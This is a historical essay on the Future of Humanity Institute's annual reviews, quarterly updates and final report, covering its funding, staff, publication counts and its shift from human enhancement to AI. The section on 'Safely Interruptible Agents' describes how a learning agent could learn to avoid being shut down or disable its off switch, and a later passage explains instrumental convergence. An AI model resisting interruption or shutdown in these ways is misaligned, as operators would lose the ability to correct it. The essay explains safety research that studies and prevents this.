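# The annual reviews, quarterly updates and final report of the Future of Humanity Institute

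## What the institute was, and its reports from 2006 to 2015

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied questions about humanity's long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. He brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study disasters that could end civilisation, technologies that could change human beings, and how to reason about such things with little evidence. FHI also reported on its own work in newsletters, lists of achievements, annual reports and, from 2016, quarterly updates.

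A gift to Oxford from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, created the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, which funded interdisciplinary projects across the university. FHI was one of these and was first planned to run for three years. According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Anders Sandberg (2024), the early research staff consisted of three salaried people besides the director. Sandberg was one of them, having joined in January 2006. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the school's direct funding ended in 2012.

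FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it and controlled its hiring and grants. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg recalls that this limited whom FHI could hire. Its neighbours were mostly ethicists. It shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and it had a sister project in the Faculty, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, also funded by James Martin. The program's June 2006 newsletter (*BEP Newsletter*, 2006) advertised weekly seminars on topics relevant to both groups, including the moral status of the embryo and cognitive enhancement.

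The Future of Humanity Institute announced four research programmes at its founding: global catastrophic risks, maximising human potential, the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. Human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic choices to raise human abilities above their normal range, was part of two of the four programmes. Artificial intelligence appeared once, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology.

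Several terms recur in FHI's publications, though most belong to the later years and the early reports largely cover other topics. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that also includes worldwide disasters from which humanity could recover. Macrostrategy is FHI's own term for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. AI safety is technical research on making AI systems do what people intend and remain correctable, while AI governance is research on the policies, institutions and international relations that shape AI. FHI still called governance research "AI strategy" in its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017). Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. FHI later ran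 joint projects with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations.

### The documents

FHI published at least eight accounts of its work between 2006 and the start of 2015.

| Date | Document | Period | Main contents known |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | Bimonthly Progress Report 1 | first months | how FHI chose its questions |
| July 2006 | Bimonthly Progress Report 2 | spring 2006 | plans for a workshop with the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences |
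| October 2006 | Bimonthly Progress Report 3 | summer 2006 | Bostrom's three streams of work; two appointments |
| April 2007 | Progress Report 4 | to spring 2007 | a coming workshop on whole brain emulation |
| 18 July 2007 | Achievement report | November 2005 to July 2007 | counts of publications; budgets and salaries |
| autumn 2009 (estimate) | Annual report | October 2008 to September 2009 | activities; donations by source |
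| about August 2010 (estimate) | Achievement report | 2008 to 2010 | publications, talks, media, policy advice |
| 8 January 2015 | "FHI in 2014" | 2014 | three sentences |

Most of the dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which Issa Rice began in 2018. It is a good guide to what existed but a poor one to detail. It lists one 2016 paper under the title of a different paper from 2005, and its dates for the 2009 and 2010 reports are guesses. The 2010 report probably dates from about August, because FHI wrote in it that its newest researcher, Eric Mandelbaum, had been in post for two months, and he arrived in June 2010.

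FHI called its newsletters bimonthly, but they came out at intervals of three, three and six months, and by April 2007 it had dropped the word. In the April 2006 issue, which Sandberg quotes, Bostrom described an "opportunistic research agenda" in which FHI would take up questions that analysis could move forward and where new insight would most help humanity steer its future. This approach gave readers no fixed plan to judge FHI against, which makes all its later reports harder to grade. By October 2006 Bostrom was describing three streams of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about big questions. Timelines Wiki cites that month's issue for the appointments of Rafaela Hillerbrand, who came to study decisions under risk and uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel, a theoretical ethicist. None of the three streams was for AI, and FHI hired nobody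 to work on it.

### Counting papers

According to Sandberg's account of the July 2007 achievement report, FHI produced 40 journal papers in twenty months, with 32 more in preparation, along with 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations.

These numbers are so high that it is unclear what FHI was counting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran much of FHI's day-to-day operations, estimated in 2014 that one researcher typically produced about four papers a year as sole or main author, as Nick Beckstead (2014) recorded in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*. At that rate, four people would produce about 27 papers in twenty months. Perhaps the early staff wrote faster, but it seems likelier that FHI counted generously and included co-authored papers, work by its unpaid research associates, or papers that people had started before they arrived. FHI's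 website also took a broad view of what was an FHI book, since Timelines Wiki found on its list a volume of essays on Wittgenstein with no obvious connection to human survival.

The figures for 2008 to 2010 survive in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI risk. Kaj Sotala (2011), in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, copied them from the second achievement report: 3 books, 22 journal articles, 34 book chapters, 95 invited lectures and conference talks, about 100 media appearances since January 2009, and 23 groups or events that had received policy advice from Bostrom or Sandberg, including the UK Home Office and the World Economic Forum. The 22 articles can't be compared with the 40 journal papers of the earlier period to find a trend, because FHI was only highlighting articles in 2010, while the 2007 total appears to be a full count. The three books are editions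 of two titles: the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, and a paperback of *Anthropic Bias*, which Bostrom had first published in 2002.

Enhancement dominated the output. Sotala looked up the 22 articles in Google Scholar and found 59 citations, 39 of them to Bostrom and Sandberg's "Cognitive Enhancement". FHI listed three events that it had organised. Two were about cognitive enhancement (improving memory, attention and other mental powers) and one was about governing in turbulent conditions. Sandberg writes that FHI's members had discussed AI as an existential risk for years and that it was among the risks that most concerned them. But it was not yet a core part of their academic research, and FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, a few months after the report.

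The 2007 and 2010 achievement reports also leave out some of FHI's best early work. In 2008 FHI held a large conference on global catastrophic risks, published the edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Oxford University Press, and issued a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, the hypothetical copying of a particular brain's workings into software. All three came too late for the 2007 report. But the book is not among the three that FHI highlighted in 2010, the conference is not among the three events, and Sotala had to add the roadmap because FHI had left it out. The dates may explain this. FHI described the period of the 2010 report as two years, so it may have begun only in the autumn of 2008, and Timelines Wiki cites the 2008-09 annual report for the roadmap. When Beckstead asked Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2014 for FHI's standout achievements from further back, the book, the conference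 and the roadmap headed the list.

Early citation counts were no better a guide to what FHI would come to value. "Probing the Improbable", by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, is a paper on why very small risk estimates can be dominated by the chance that the underlying argument is wrong. It had 5 citations when Sotala checked, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also named it as a standout. He did not name "Cognitive Enhancement", which had 39, and mentioned human enhancement only in a closing item on FHI's wider body of work. Sotala had warned that papers from 2010 had barely had time to collect citations, and that the enhancement paper had been online in draft since 2006.

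The counts are decent evidence that a very small group was busy and could get its work past academic editors, which was in some doubt given FHI's subject matter, but they are weak evidence about whether the work served FHI's purpose. In June 2011 a LessWrong commenter complained that hardly anyone at FHI besides Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to study AI risk. Bostrom answered that much of the spread of topics came from a lack of unrestricted money. He wrote that "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing work less relevant to the problems FHI cared about. Sandberg reprints Bostrom's reply in the final report and gives a similar account of FHI's first big grant, for ENHANCE, an EU-funded project on human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. He says FHI's researchers wrote the "deliverables" and tried to protect some time for the questions they really wanted to pursue.

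Bostrom's comment is a little less reliable because he was talking to possible donors and arguing that they should give without conditions. Sandberg had no such reason to repeat it in 2024, after the institute had closed. If both are right, FHI produced a good part of its early publications to stay funded. But unrestricted money would not necessarily have produced only relevant work. Carl Shulman, a researcher who knew FHI well, said in the same discussion that it is hard to move academics off their existing research agendas, and guessed that FHI got one researcher of the quality of Sandberg or Toby Ord for every two or three it hired.

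### FHI beside the Singularity Institute

Sotala had compiled the numbers to decide where to donate. The alternative was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit that worked on the same danger outside any university and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had no achievement report, so Sotala went through its blog and publications page. He found 15 papers for the three years, with one citation between them. The Singularity Institute also had achievements of kinds that a list like FHI's didn't cover: the Sequences, roughly a million words of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky on rationality; LessWrong, with more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010; and the annual Singularity Summits. Sotala judged FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", but noted that FHI was less focused on AI.

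Sotala's comparison also listed the Singularity Institute's 27 visiting fellows among its achievements. In the replies, a commenter called SilasBarta objected that the fellows were more of an input than an output, since they would count for just as much on the list if they had done nothing. JoshuaFox pointed out that an academic conference and a public summit serve different purposes, so they can't be ranked by attendance. He and several others also wanted output measured against resources, and commenters tried to work out the figures themselves.

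David Althaus consulted the 2008-09 annual report, in which FHI wrote that about half its budget came from the James Martin School and about half from philanthropists, and listed the gifts. They add up to roughly £231,000, of which one anonymous donor gave £161,308. Doubling the total gives a budget of about £462,000, or $711,000 at the time. The Singularity Institute's revenue was $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. On these figures, the two organisations' budgets were not far apart, and FHI's lead in papers and citations owed little to money. The estimate depends heavily on the phrase "approximately half", though, and nobody in the thread had FHI's actual spending for that year.

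Althaus then noticed that the salaries he could find came to only about £180,000, and asked where the rest had gone. Shulman answered that it went on overheads: charges to the university and the department, rent, conferences, travel and pensions. Althaus also wondered whether FHI could use the money it had, because it recorded spending just £135,815 of its £263,113 budget for the year from November 2006. Spending was probably low because the year wasn't over. If these figures come from the report of July 2007, as their dates suggest, the financial year still had about four months to run.

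Staffing also complicates the comparison. FHI wrote in the 2010 report that it had been short-staffed: one research fellow was on maternity leave, Mandelbaum had only just arrived, and Bostrom and Sandberg had been the only research staff for half of the two years. Two people can hardly have covered four research programmes. This makes the volume of work more striking, but it also means the published record of those years largely follows the two men's interests and the terms of their grants.

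### The gap after 2010

After the second achievement report, FHI published little about itself. According to a 2012 note preserved on Timelines Wiki, Ó hÉigeartaigh was working overtime to cover for a missing administrator and planned to release a new achievement report within a few months. No such report has come to light, and Rice, who looked for it years later, found nothing after the one that ends in 2010.

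Shortage of staff is part of the explanation, but Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead another in April 2014. FHI was still writing progress reports for its institutional funders, who had asked it not to keep the reports online. Individuals could have them on request. The funders had influence because more than 80 per cent of FHI's money came from industry and academic sources, through two large projects. Their request does not fully explain the missing achievement report, since FHI could have listed its publications without showing anyone a funder's document. But it had little reason to do so when its funders already had their own reports. The gap is therefore in what FHI published, since it went on reporting to a smaller audience in these years.

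This is a pity, because FHI turned to AI in these years, and Beckstead's notes are the nearest thing to a public account of them. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers that he was likely to ask it easy questions. The list of recent achievements he recorded begins with Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence) and a paper on preventing existential risk, followed by research on AI risk by six named people. Four years earlier, AI had not appeared even in FHI's list of events.

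FHI ended its public silence on 8 January 2015 with "FHI in 2014", a post of three sentences. It claimed over 20 publications and policy reports and over 1,000 media pieces about its research, named the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the highlight of the year, and hoped for more success "with your support". It listed no papers and gave no budget. The publication figure seems low given what Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Beckstead nine months before. Nine researchers at four papers each should have produced about 36 papers, and "over 20" includes policy reports as well. Either the rule of thumb was optimistic or FHI had become stricter about what it counted. The media figure can't be compared with the 100 appearances in the 2010 report either, because an article about someone's research is different from an interview with the researcher.

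The Singularity Institute's successor, MIRI, published a proper review for the same year, which reversed the position at the time of Sotala's comparison, when only FHI had a report to copy from. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) begins by reporting that the number of full-time technical researchers had grown from one to four, that around 85 people had attended its local workshops, and that about 25 had confirmed for an introductory workshop that summer. A longer account of the year's activities follows. MIRI thanked its donors for making this progress possible. It depended on their donations and had to show them what it had done, whereas FHI in 2014 drew most of its income from institutions that received their reports privately.

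## The 2016 annual review and the quarterly updates

FHI started reporting to the public again in the summer of 2016, when it had new grants for AI research and was hiring. It posted short quarterly updates on its website, and in January 2017 it added the seven-page *Future of Humanity Institute Annual Review 2016*.

The review and most of the updates follow roughly the same plan. FHI sorted its research into macrostrategy, AI safety, AI strategy and biological risk, by which it mostly meant dangerous pathogens and the misuse of biotechnology. It listed papers, workshops and meetings with officials, and usually hires, departures and money as well. For most of 2017 it also included a short paragraph on each researcher. Reading these paragraphs in sequence, one can trace a project from its first mention to publication, or to the point where FHI stopped mentioning it.

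| Issue | Months covered | Main news |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2016 | April to June 2016 | Leike and Brundage hired; "Safely Interruptible Agents" |
| Autumn 2016 | July to September 2016 | three papers; William MacAskill hired |
| Annual review | 2016 | growth, pledges, plans for 2017 |
| Q1 2017 | January to March 2017 | workshop on the misuse of AI; spending forecast |
| Q2 2017 | April to June 2017 | survey of AI researchers; more office space |
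| Autumn 2017 | July to September 2017 | Allan Dafoe on leave from Yale to work at FHI |
| Winter 2017 | October to December 2017 | Governance of AI Program |
| Winter 2020 | January to March 2020 | Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*; advice on COVID-19 |

The full text of the autumn 2016 issue has not turned up, though FHI kept a two-sentence summary of it on its website. No quarterly update for 2018 or 2019 has turned up, nor has an annual review for any year after 2016. FHI's list of posts includes neither between the winter 2017 and winter 2020 issues. This doesn't prove that FHI wrote none, because the list also omits the first two updates of 2017. The winter 2020 issue is the last known update.

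### The figures for 2016

FHI reported that it had grown by a third during 2016, to about 24 people. This total includes support staff and research associates, some of whom had their main jobs elsewhere. That growth implies a gain of about six people, from about 18, but FHI named seven hires and three departures, a net gain of four. Temporary staff or new associates may explain the difference.

Only some of the seven hires added to FHI's research staff. Two of them, the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, came to set up a separate institute. A third, the machine-learning researcher Jan Leike, had been presented in the summer update as an expansion of FHI's research capacity (FHI, 2016). By the time of the annual review he had moved to the AI company DeepMind, which FHI mentioned in a parenthesis. The other four were Miles Brundage, who came to work on AI policy; Piers Millett,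 a former acting head of the United Nations unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention; a research project manager; and an administrator. Millett's arrival probably changed FHI the most, because he was its first specialist in international policy on biotechnology.

FHI also raised £1.4m in new pledges. A pledge may cover several years, so this figure can't be compared directly with annual costs, which FHI (2017) expected to be about £1.3m for 2017. With a large grant from Open Philanthropy early that year, FHI thought its money would last until early 2020.

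The media count is the weakest number in the review. FHI took its figure of about 2,500 mentions in 2016 from Google News, where a search for a name can return reprints and passing quotations as easily as articles about research. One mention was a *Wired* interview in which President Obama discussed Bostrom's work. The count is still some evidence that FHI had become well known.

### DeepMind and safe interruption

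FHI opened the review's section on AI safety with its collaboration with DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. Researchers from the two organisations met every week and held a monthly seminar that alternated between Oxford and London. At the last seminar before the review, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group on machines that learn what a person wants by cooperating with that person.

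The joint publications suggest the collaboration was real. Leike won a best student paper award for work with Orseau and two others, and as late as 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute listed a paper that its researcher Ryan Carey wrote with two authors from DeepMind. "Safely Interruptible Agents", which Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of FHI presented at a conference in June 2016, was the most prominent joint paper.

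Their paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward. Suppose a warehouse robot receives one reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. It often rains, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the robot loses the reward for many of its trips. It may then learn to stay inside, although the operator never wanted that. If it could reach the off switch, it might learn to disable it. Either could happen simply because the learning rule treats interruptions as part of the task, even if the agent has no wish to survive.

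Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. While the operator is intervening, the agent follows a different policy, as if it had chosen those actions itself. The two researchers called an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns.

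One common rule, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Because of the maximum, Q-learning values the new situation by the best action available there, whatever the agent actually does next. If the operator forces a different action, this does not affect the estimate, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible.

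A second rule, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. If the operator imposed that action, its value affects the estimate for the previous step, and the agent gradually learns to avoid situations where interruptions are common. A simple fix is to update with the action the agent would have chosen if it had not been interrupted.

The proof allows interruptions to become very frequent, but the agent must still get enough chances to explore every option. For Q-learning and Sarsa, it also assumes a world small enough for the agent to visit every situation repeatedly. The guarantee covers what the agent eventually learns, not how it behaves while learning. Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result in deterministic environments for idealised agents that no computer could run. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a blog post announcing the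 work, this was a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building agents that let people correct them. That description seems fair, because the paper isolated one way in which training could teach an agent to resist its operators and showed how to remove it, though an agent might have other reasons to resist.

FHI reported in both the summer update and the annual review that over a hundred media articles had mentioned the paper and that two of DeepMind's founders had pinned tweets about it. MIRI was more guarded, describing the coverage as "often hyperbolic" in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit working on risks from powerful technologies, reposted as *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (2016).

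### Asking the experts about AI

FHI wrote in the annual review that Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe and John Salvatier had completed a survey of AI experts' predictions, which would probably be published in 2017. The survey appeared in May 2017 as "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", with Evans and Baobao Zhang as additional authors.

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave dates for set probabilities, and others gave probabilities for set dates. Grace and her colleagues combined the answers into one forecast, which gave a 10 per cent chance of reaching that point within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance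 within 45, or by about 2061.

The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and their combined forecast was more than 120 years away. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. A gap of over 75 years between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In its Q2 2017 update, the Future of Humanity Institute warned that the estimates were subjective and not necessarily accurate forecasts.

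Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has repeated the survey. In 2022, 738 researchers responded, and the 50 per cent date was about 2060, almost unchanged from 2016. In 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 researchers from a wider set of conferences, and the date fell to 2047. The forecast for all occupations also moved closer, to 2116. The 2023 survey was the first after ChatGPT's release, and the sudden change suggests that researchers were reacting to events, so the original figure of 45 years is best read as a record of opinion in 2016.

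FHI's reports list this survey repeatedly, so a tally of FHI's output based on them would count it several times. The 2016 review lists it as complete, and the Q2 2017 update lists it as a key output. In the winter 2017 update, FHI (2018) announced that the survey had come 16th in a list of that year's most discussed academic papers. The 2018 report of FHI's governance group lists it again as a journal article.

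### From AI strategy to GovAI

In the 2016 review, FHI described AI strategy as a field where it had "a comparative advantage". A handful of people did most of the work. Bostrom had finished a paper on openness in AI development, which weighed the benefits of sharing results, such as trust and faster research, against the risks. Carrick Flynn, the new research project manager, and Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale, had founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group. It had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. That was far more people than FHI had, so most of them must have been students or had other jobs.

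FHI wanted to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus" in 2017. It was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top American university, unnamed but almost certainly Dafoe. In its autumn update, FHI reported that Dafoe had taken a year's leave from Yale and was organising the strategy team with Flynn. He was also drafting a research agenda, and he and Brundage had written evidence for a House of Lords committee on AI. A younger group around them included Ben Garfinkel, who studied cases of international governance, and Jade Leung, a doctoral student in international relations.

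The team became a formal programme at the end of the year, when FHI announced the Governance of AI Program in its winter 2017 update, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but concentrate on more advanced future systems.

Brundage's main project came out soon afterwards. It grew out of a workshop on "bad actors" and AI in February 2017, where FHI and two Cambridge centres brought together more than 30 experts. FHI promised a report, wrote that autumn that Brundage was finishing it, and published it with its partners on 20 February 2018 as "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence". The report had 26 authors, including people from OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

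"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" examined how AI would change attacks by criminals, states and others over about the next five years. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, because software could do work that had needed skilled people, such as tailoring fraudulent emails to individual victims. It also predicted new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice or turning swarms of drones on a target, and attacks that were more precise and harder to trace. It sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security, the last covering surveillance and propaganda.

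Their recommendations were less specific. They wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider misuse before publishing. They also wanted the field to involve more kinds of people in the discussion and to learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the maker privately before announcing it. Their most contentious idea, which they mostly proposed as a question to explore, was that some AI research might be too dangerous to publish in full. This went against the field's habits. The five-year period they considered ended in 2023, by which time fraudsters were using cloned voices.

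The governance group (GovAI) published its own annual report on its first full year. According to GovAI, over 50 outlets featured the misuse report. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the Cambridge partners, later presented the misuse report's recommendations to the European Union's expert group on AI, according to its *Six Month Report* (2019). This shows that the recommendations reached officials, but not that anyone adopted them.

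GovAI, which had renamed itself the Center for the Governance of AI, had five full-time researchers at the end of 2018. Dafoe signed the report as director. He had published his research agenda, which set out the field's problems for newcomers. Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" compared China's plans for AI with its earlier technology policies and included an index for measuring any country's AI potential. Ding later gave evidence to a US commission on relations with China.

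GovAI claimed more than ten research outputs for the year, but not all were new. The misuse report grew out of a workshop held before the programme existed. The expert survey dated from 2017. FHI had already reported "Policy Desiderata", a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on governing superintelligence, as a working paper in 2016. GovAI could count the survey and "Policy Desiderata" again because a journal had published the first and the second was to be a chapter in an Oxford University Press book. Even so, about seven other works in a year is a good rate for five people, and several were long reports.

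In 2019, GovAI grew to seven core researchers and produced nine academic publications and a major report. Its first doctoral student also graduated that year. GovAI left Oxford in 2021.

Hires elsewhere in FHI are harder to follow after 2017 because the updates are missing. The main addition was the Research Scholars Programme, which gave people early in their careers time to explore important questions. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, a new Open Philanthropy grant helped launch it in 2018. When the first ten scholars finished, FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gave the plans of eight. One was going to a research centre on emerging technology and another to Oxford's new institute for AI ethics. Cassidy Nelson was staying at FHI as acting co-leader of its biotechnology team.

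### How the plans turned out

FHI wrote these reports partly for supporters. In the first two updates of 2017, it described its finances as healthy, said it still accepted donations, and named someone to contact. The tone is cheerful throughout, so the best way to test the reports is to check whether FHI did what it said it would.

FHI kept several promises quickly. The expert survey and the misuse workshop took place on schedule, and Dafoe's recruitment apparently did too. FHI expected to get more rooms in its building, and by mid-2017 it had secured 50 per cent more office space. It had also promised more research on AI arriving unexpectedly soon. Bostrom started a project on this in early 2017, and Owen Cotton-Barratt led a workshop on measures that people could put in place quickly. None of the later updates lists a publication from either.

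The proposed Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism also opened, as the Global Priorities Institute, with Greaves as its first director. In the summer of 2016 FHI had called it a programme on the philosophical foundations of effective altruism, and a year later it was still only "proposed". The institute used philosophy and economics to study effective altruism, as FHI had described, but it was a separate centre. FHI therefore slightly overstated its own hiring for 2016 by including MacAskill and Greaves.

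Papers were less predictable. In the review, FHI described Ord's "Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb" as forthcoming in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but it came out in 2022 as a report from GovAI. Ord's book on existential risk, which he had only begun to prepare in 2016, appeared two years earlier. Brundage's mathematical model of openness in AI seems to have been abandoned. He was turning it into a computer simulation at the end of 2016 and was still working on it in early 2017, but the next two updates don't mention it in their accounts of his work, and it isn't on GovAI's list for 2018. Perhaps it failed, or perhaps he was too busy with the misuse report. Projects usually disappeared from the updates this way, without an explanation from FHI.

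The claims of influence on governments vary in strength. Anyone can check that a House of Commons committee cited evidence from Cotton-Barratt and from a joint project of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism in its October 2016 report on robotics and AI. The claim about Finland is less certain. FHI researchers visited Helsinki in 2016 and attended meetings at the president's office, and in early 2017 they published a report for the Finnish government whose recommendations included more cooperation on planning for extreme pandemics. That autumn FHI announced that Finland's president had spoken at the United Nations about reducing biological risks, "following FHI's advice on the subject area". The successive reports make the contact believable, but they can't show that he would have left the subject out without FHI's advice.

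The updates are therefore good evidence of who worked at FHI and when it held events, but poorer evidence of how well things were going. In them, FHI thanked departing staff and wished them well, but did not mention disputes, including the difficulties with the Faculty that Sandberg later described. The closest it came was an item in the autumn 2017 list of Dafoe's activities, "developing the relationship with the University of Oxford", which it did not explain.

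## The final report's history of the institute

FHI's last known quarterly update covers the first months of 2020. The next general account of the institute was Sandberg's final report, which entered Oxford's research archive on 12 April 2024, four days before the institute closed. Sandberg, who had worked there for eighteen years, calls the report an epitaph and an oral history. Colleagues gave him material, but he wrote from his own perspective, and he warns that the report "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

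The history takes up twelve of the report's 92 pages, and a survey of FHI's research by topic takes up more than thirty. Sandberg then lists the concepts he credits to FHI, describes its work with the public and the media, and draws lessons for anyone who wants to start something similar. The appendices contain old mission statements, logos and 25 pages of photographs. The report has no annual accounts or full list of staff, and most of the funding figures are in one long footnote, so readers need other records to check the history.

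### From enhancement to AI

Sandberg divides the history into early days, maturation and final years. In the early days the Martin School's grant paid for a few salaries, and human enhancement was the main subject. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the ENHANCE project had a coordinator in Bristol and covered attempts to make people think better, feel happier, live longer or do better at sport. FHI and the Uehiro Centre worked on the part about thinking.

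The "reversal test", which Bostrom and Ord published in 2006, is an example of FHI's work on human enhancement. Many people object to raising human intelligence, so Bostrom and Ord asked whether lowering it would be better. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad must believe that the present level is close to ideal, and should be able to say why. If they can't, they may object only because they prefer things as they are.

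By 2010 FHI was winding down this work. Sandberg writes that the academic debate had settled into a few fixed positions, and that enhancement looked likely to matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

Much of the case for worrying about such machines rests on two claims that Bostrom and Armstrong defended in papers from 2012 and 2013. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as getting resources and avoiding being switched off. If both are right, a superintelligent machine could be dangerous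 even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued instead in 2019 that people could get most of the benefits from a collection of specialised AI services, with little need for a single agent pursuing its own goals.

FHI hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong had already written a technical report for FHI in 2010. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded DeepMind, spoke at the January 2011 conference, where FHI passed around an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Further AI conferences followed in 2012 and 2013.

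The journalist Tom Ough describes the same turn to AI in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history for the magazine *Asterisk*. His account isn't fully independent of Sandberg's report, which he quotes on how FHI chose its topics, but he also interviewed former staff. He puts more weight than the report does on events outside Oxford, where AI research was coming out of a long slump. A second Martin School grant, which FHI won in 2011 to study long-range technological change, probably helped too, since it suited work on AI far better than ENHANCE had.

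### The money

| Source | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3m | 2006 to 2012 |
| Martin School, future technology programme | £1.2m | 2012 to 2014 |
| Amlin | £0.9m | 2013 to 2016 |
| Private donors | £760,000 | before 2016 |
| European Research Council | €2m | awarded 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3m | 2018 |

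Amlin was a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Its industry relied on a few shared models of catastrophes such as storms, and Amlin wanted to know whether an error in one of them could harm many companies at once. By 2015 the collaboration had produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg found it useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI.

The European grant was closer to FHI's interests. As the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) explains, Bostrom wanted a better guide than the precautionary principle, which tells people to avoid a risky technology until science has settled the doubts about it. That advice fails when the research needed to settle those doubts is itself dangerous, as with experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

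Sandberg says that from 2005 to 2016 the Martin School supplied 60 per cent of the funding, Amlin 20 per cent and private donors 20 per cent. By his own figures, the school gave £2.5m of a total of £4.16m, which is 60 per cent, while Amlin gave 22 per cent and private donors 18 per cent. Including a further £225,000 that one donor added to the future technology programme hardly changes these shares. The split is also consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement in 2014 that two large projects supplied over 80 per cent of FHI's money, by which he almost certainly meant the technology programme and Amlin.

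But the split leaves out several grants from the same years. ENHANCE is missing, although Sandberg calls it FHI's first major project. The European grant is missing too, as are the awards that FHI researchers won in 2015 from a programme funded mainly by Elon Musk. Sandberg puts those awards at $1.8m. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5m of that for a research centre under Bostrom. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* describes the centre as a joint venture with Cambridge, so FHI may not have kept the whole sum. Perhaps Sandberg left out the 2015 awards because most of the spending came later. Counting them in full would bring the Martin School's share below 40 per cent.

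The £13.3m from Open Philanthropy, the American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was a maximum. The Oxford Martin School announced "up to" that amount in October 2018, with £6m committed at the start. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the foundation eventually committed $12.25m, a little over £9m at 2018 exchange rates, and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. Sandberg himself says FHI never spent a large part of the grant.

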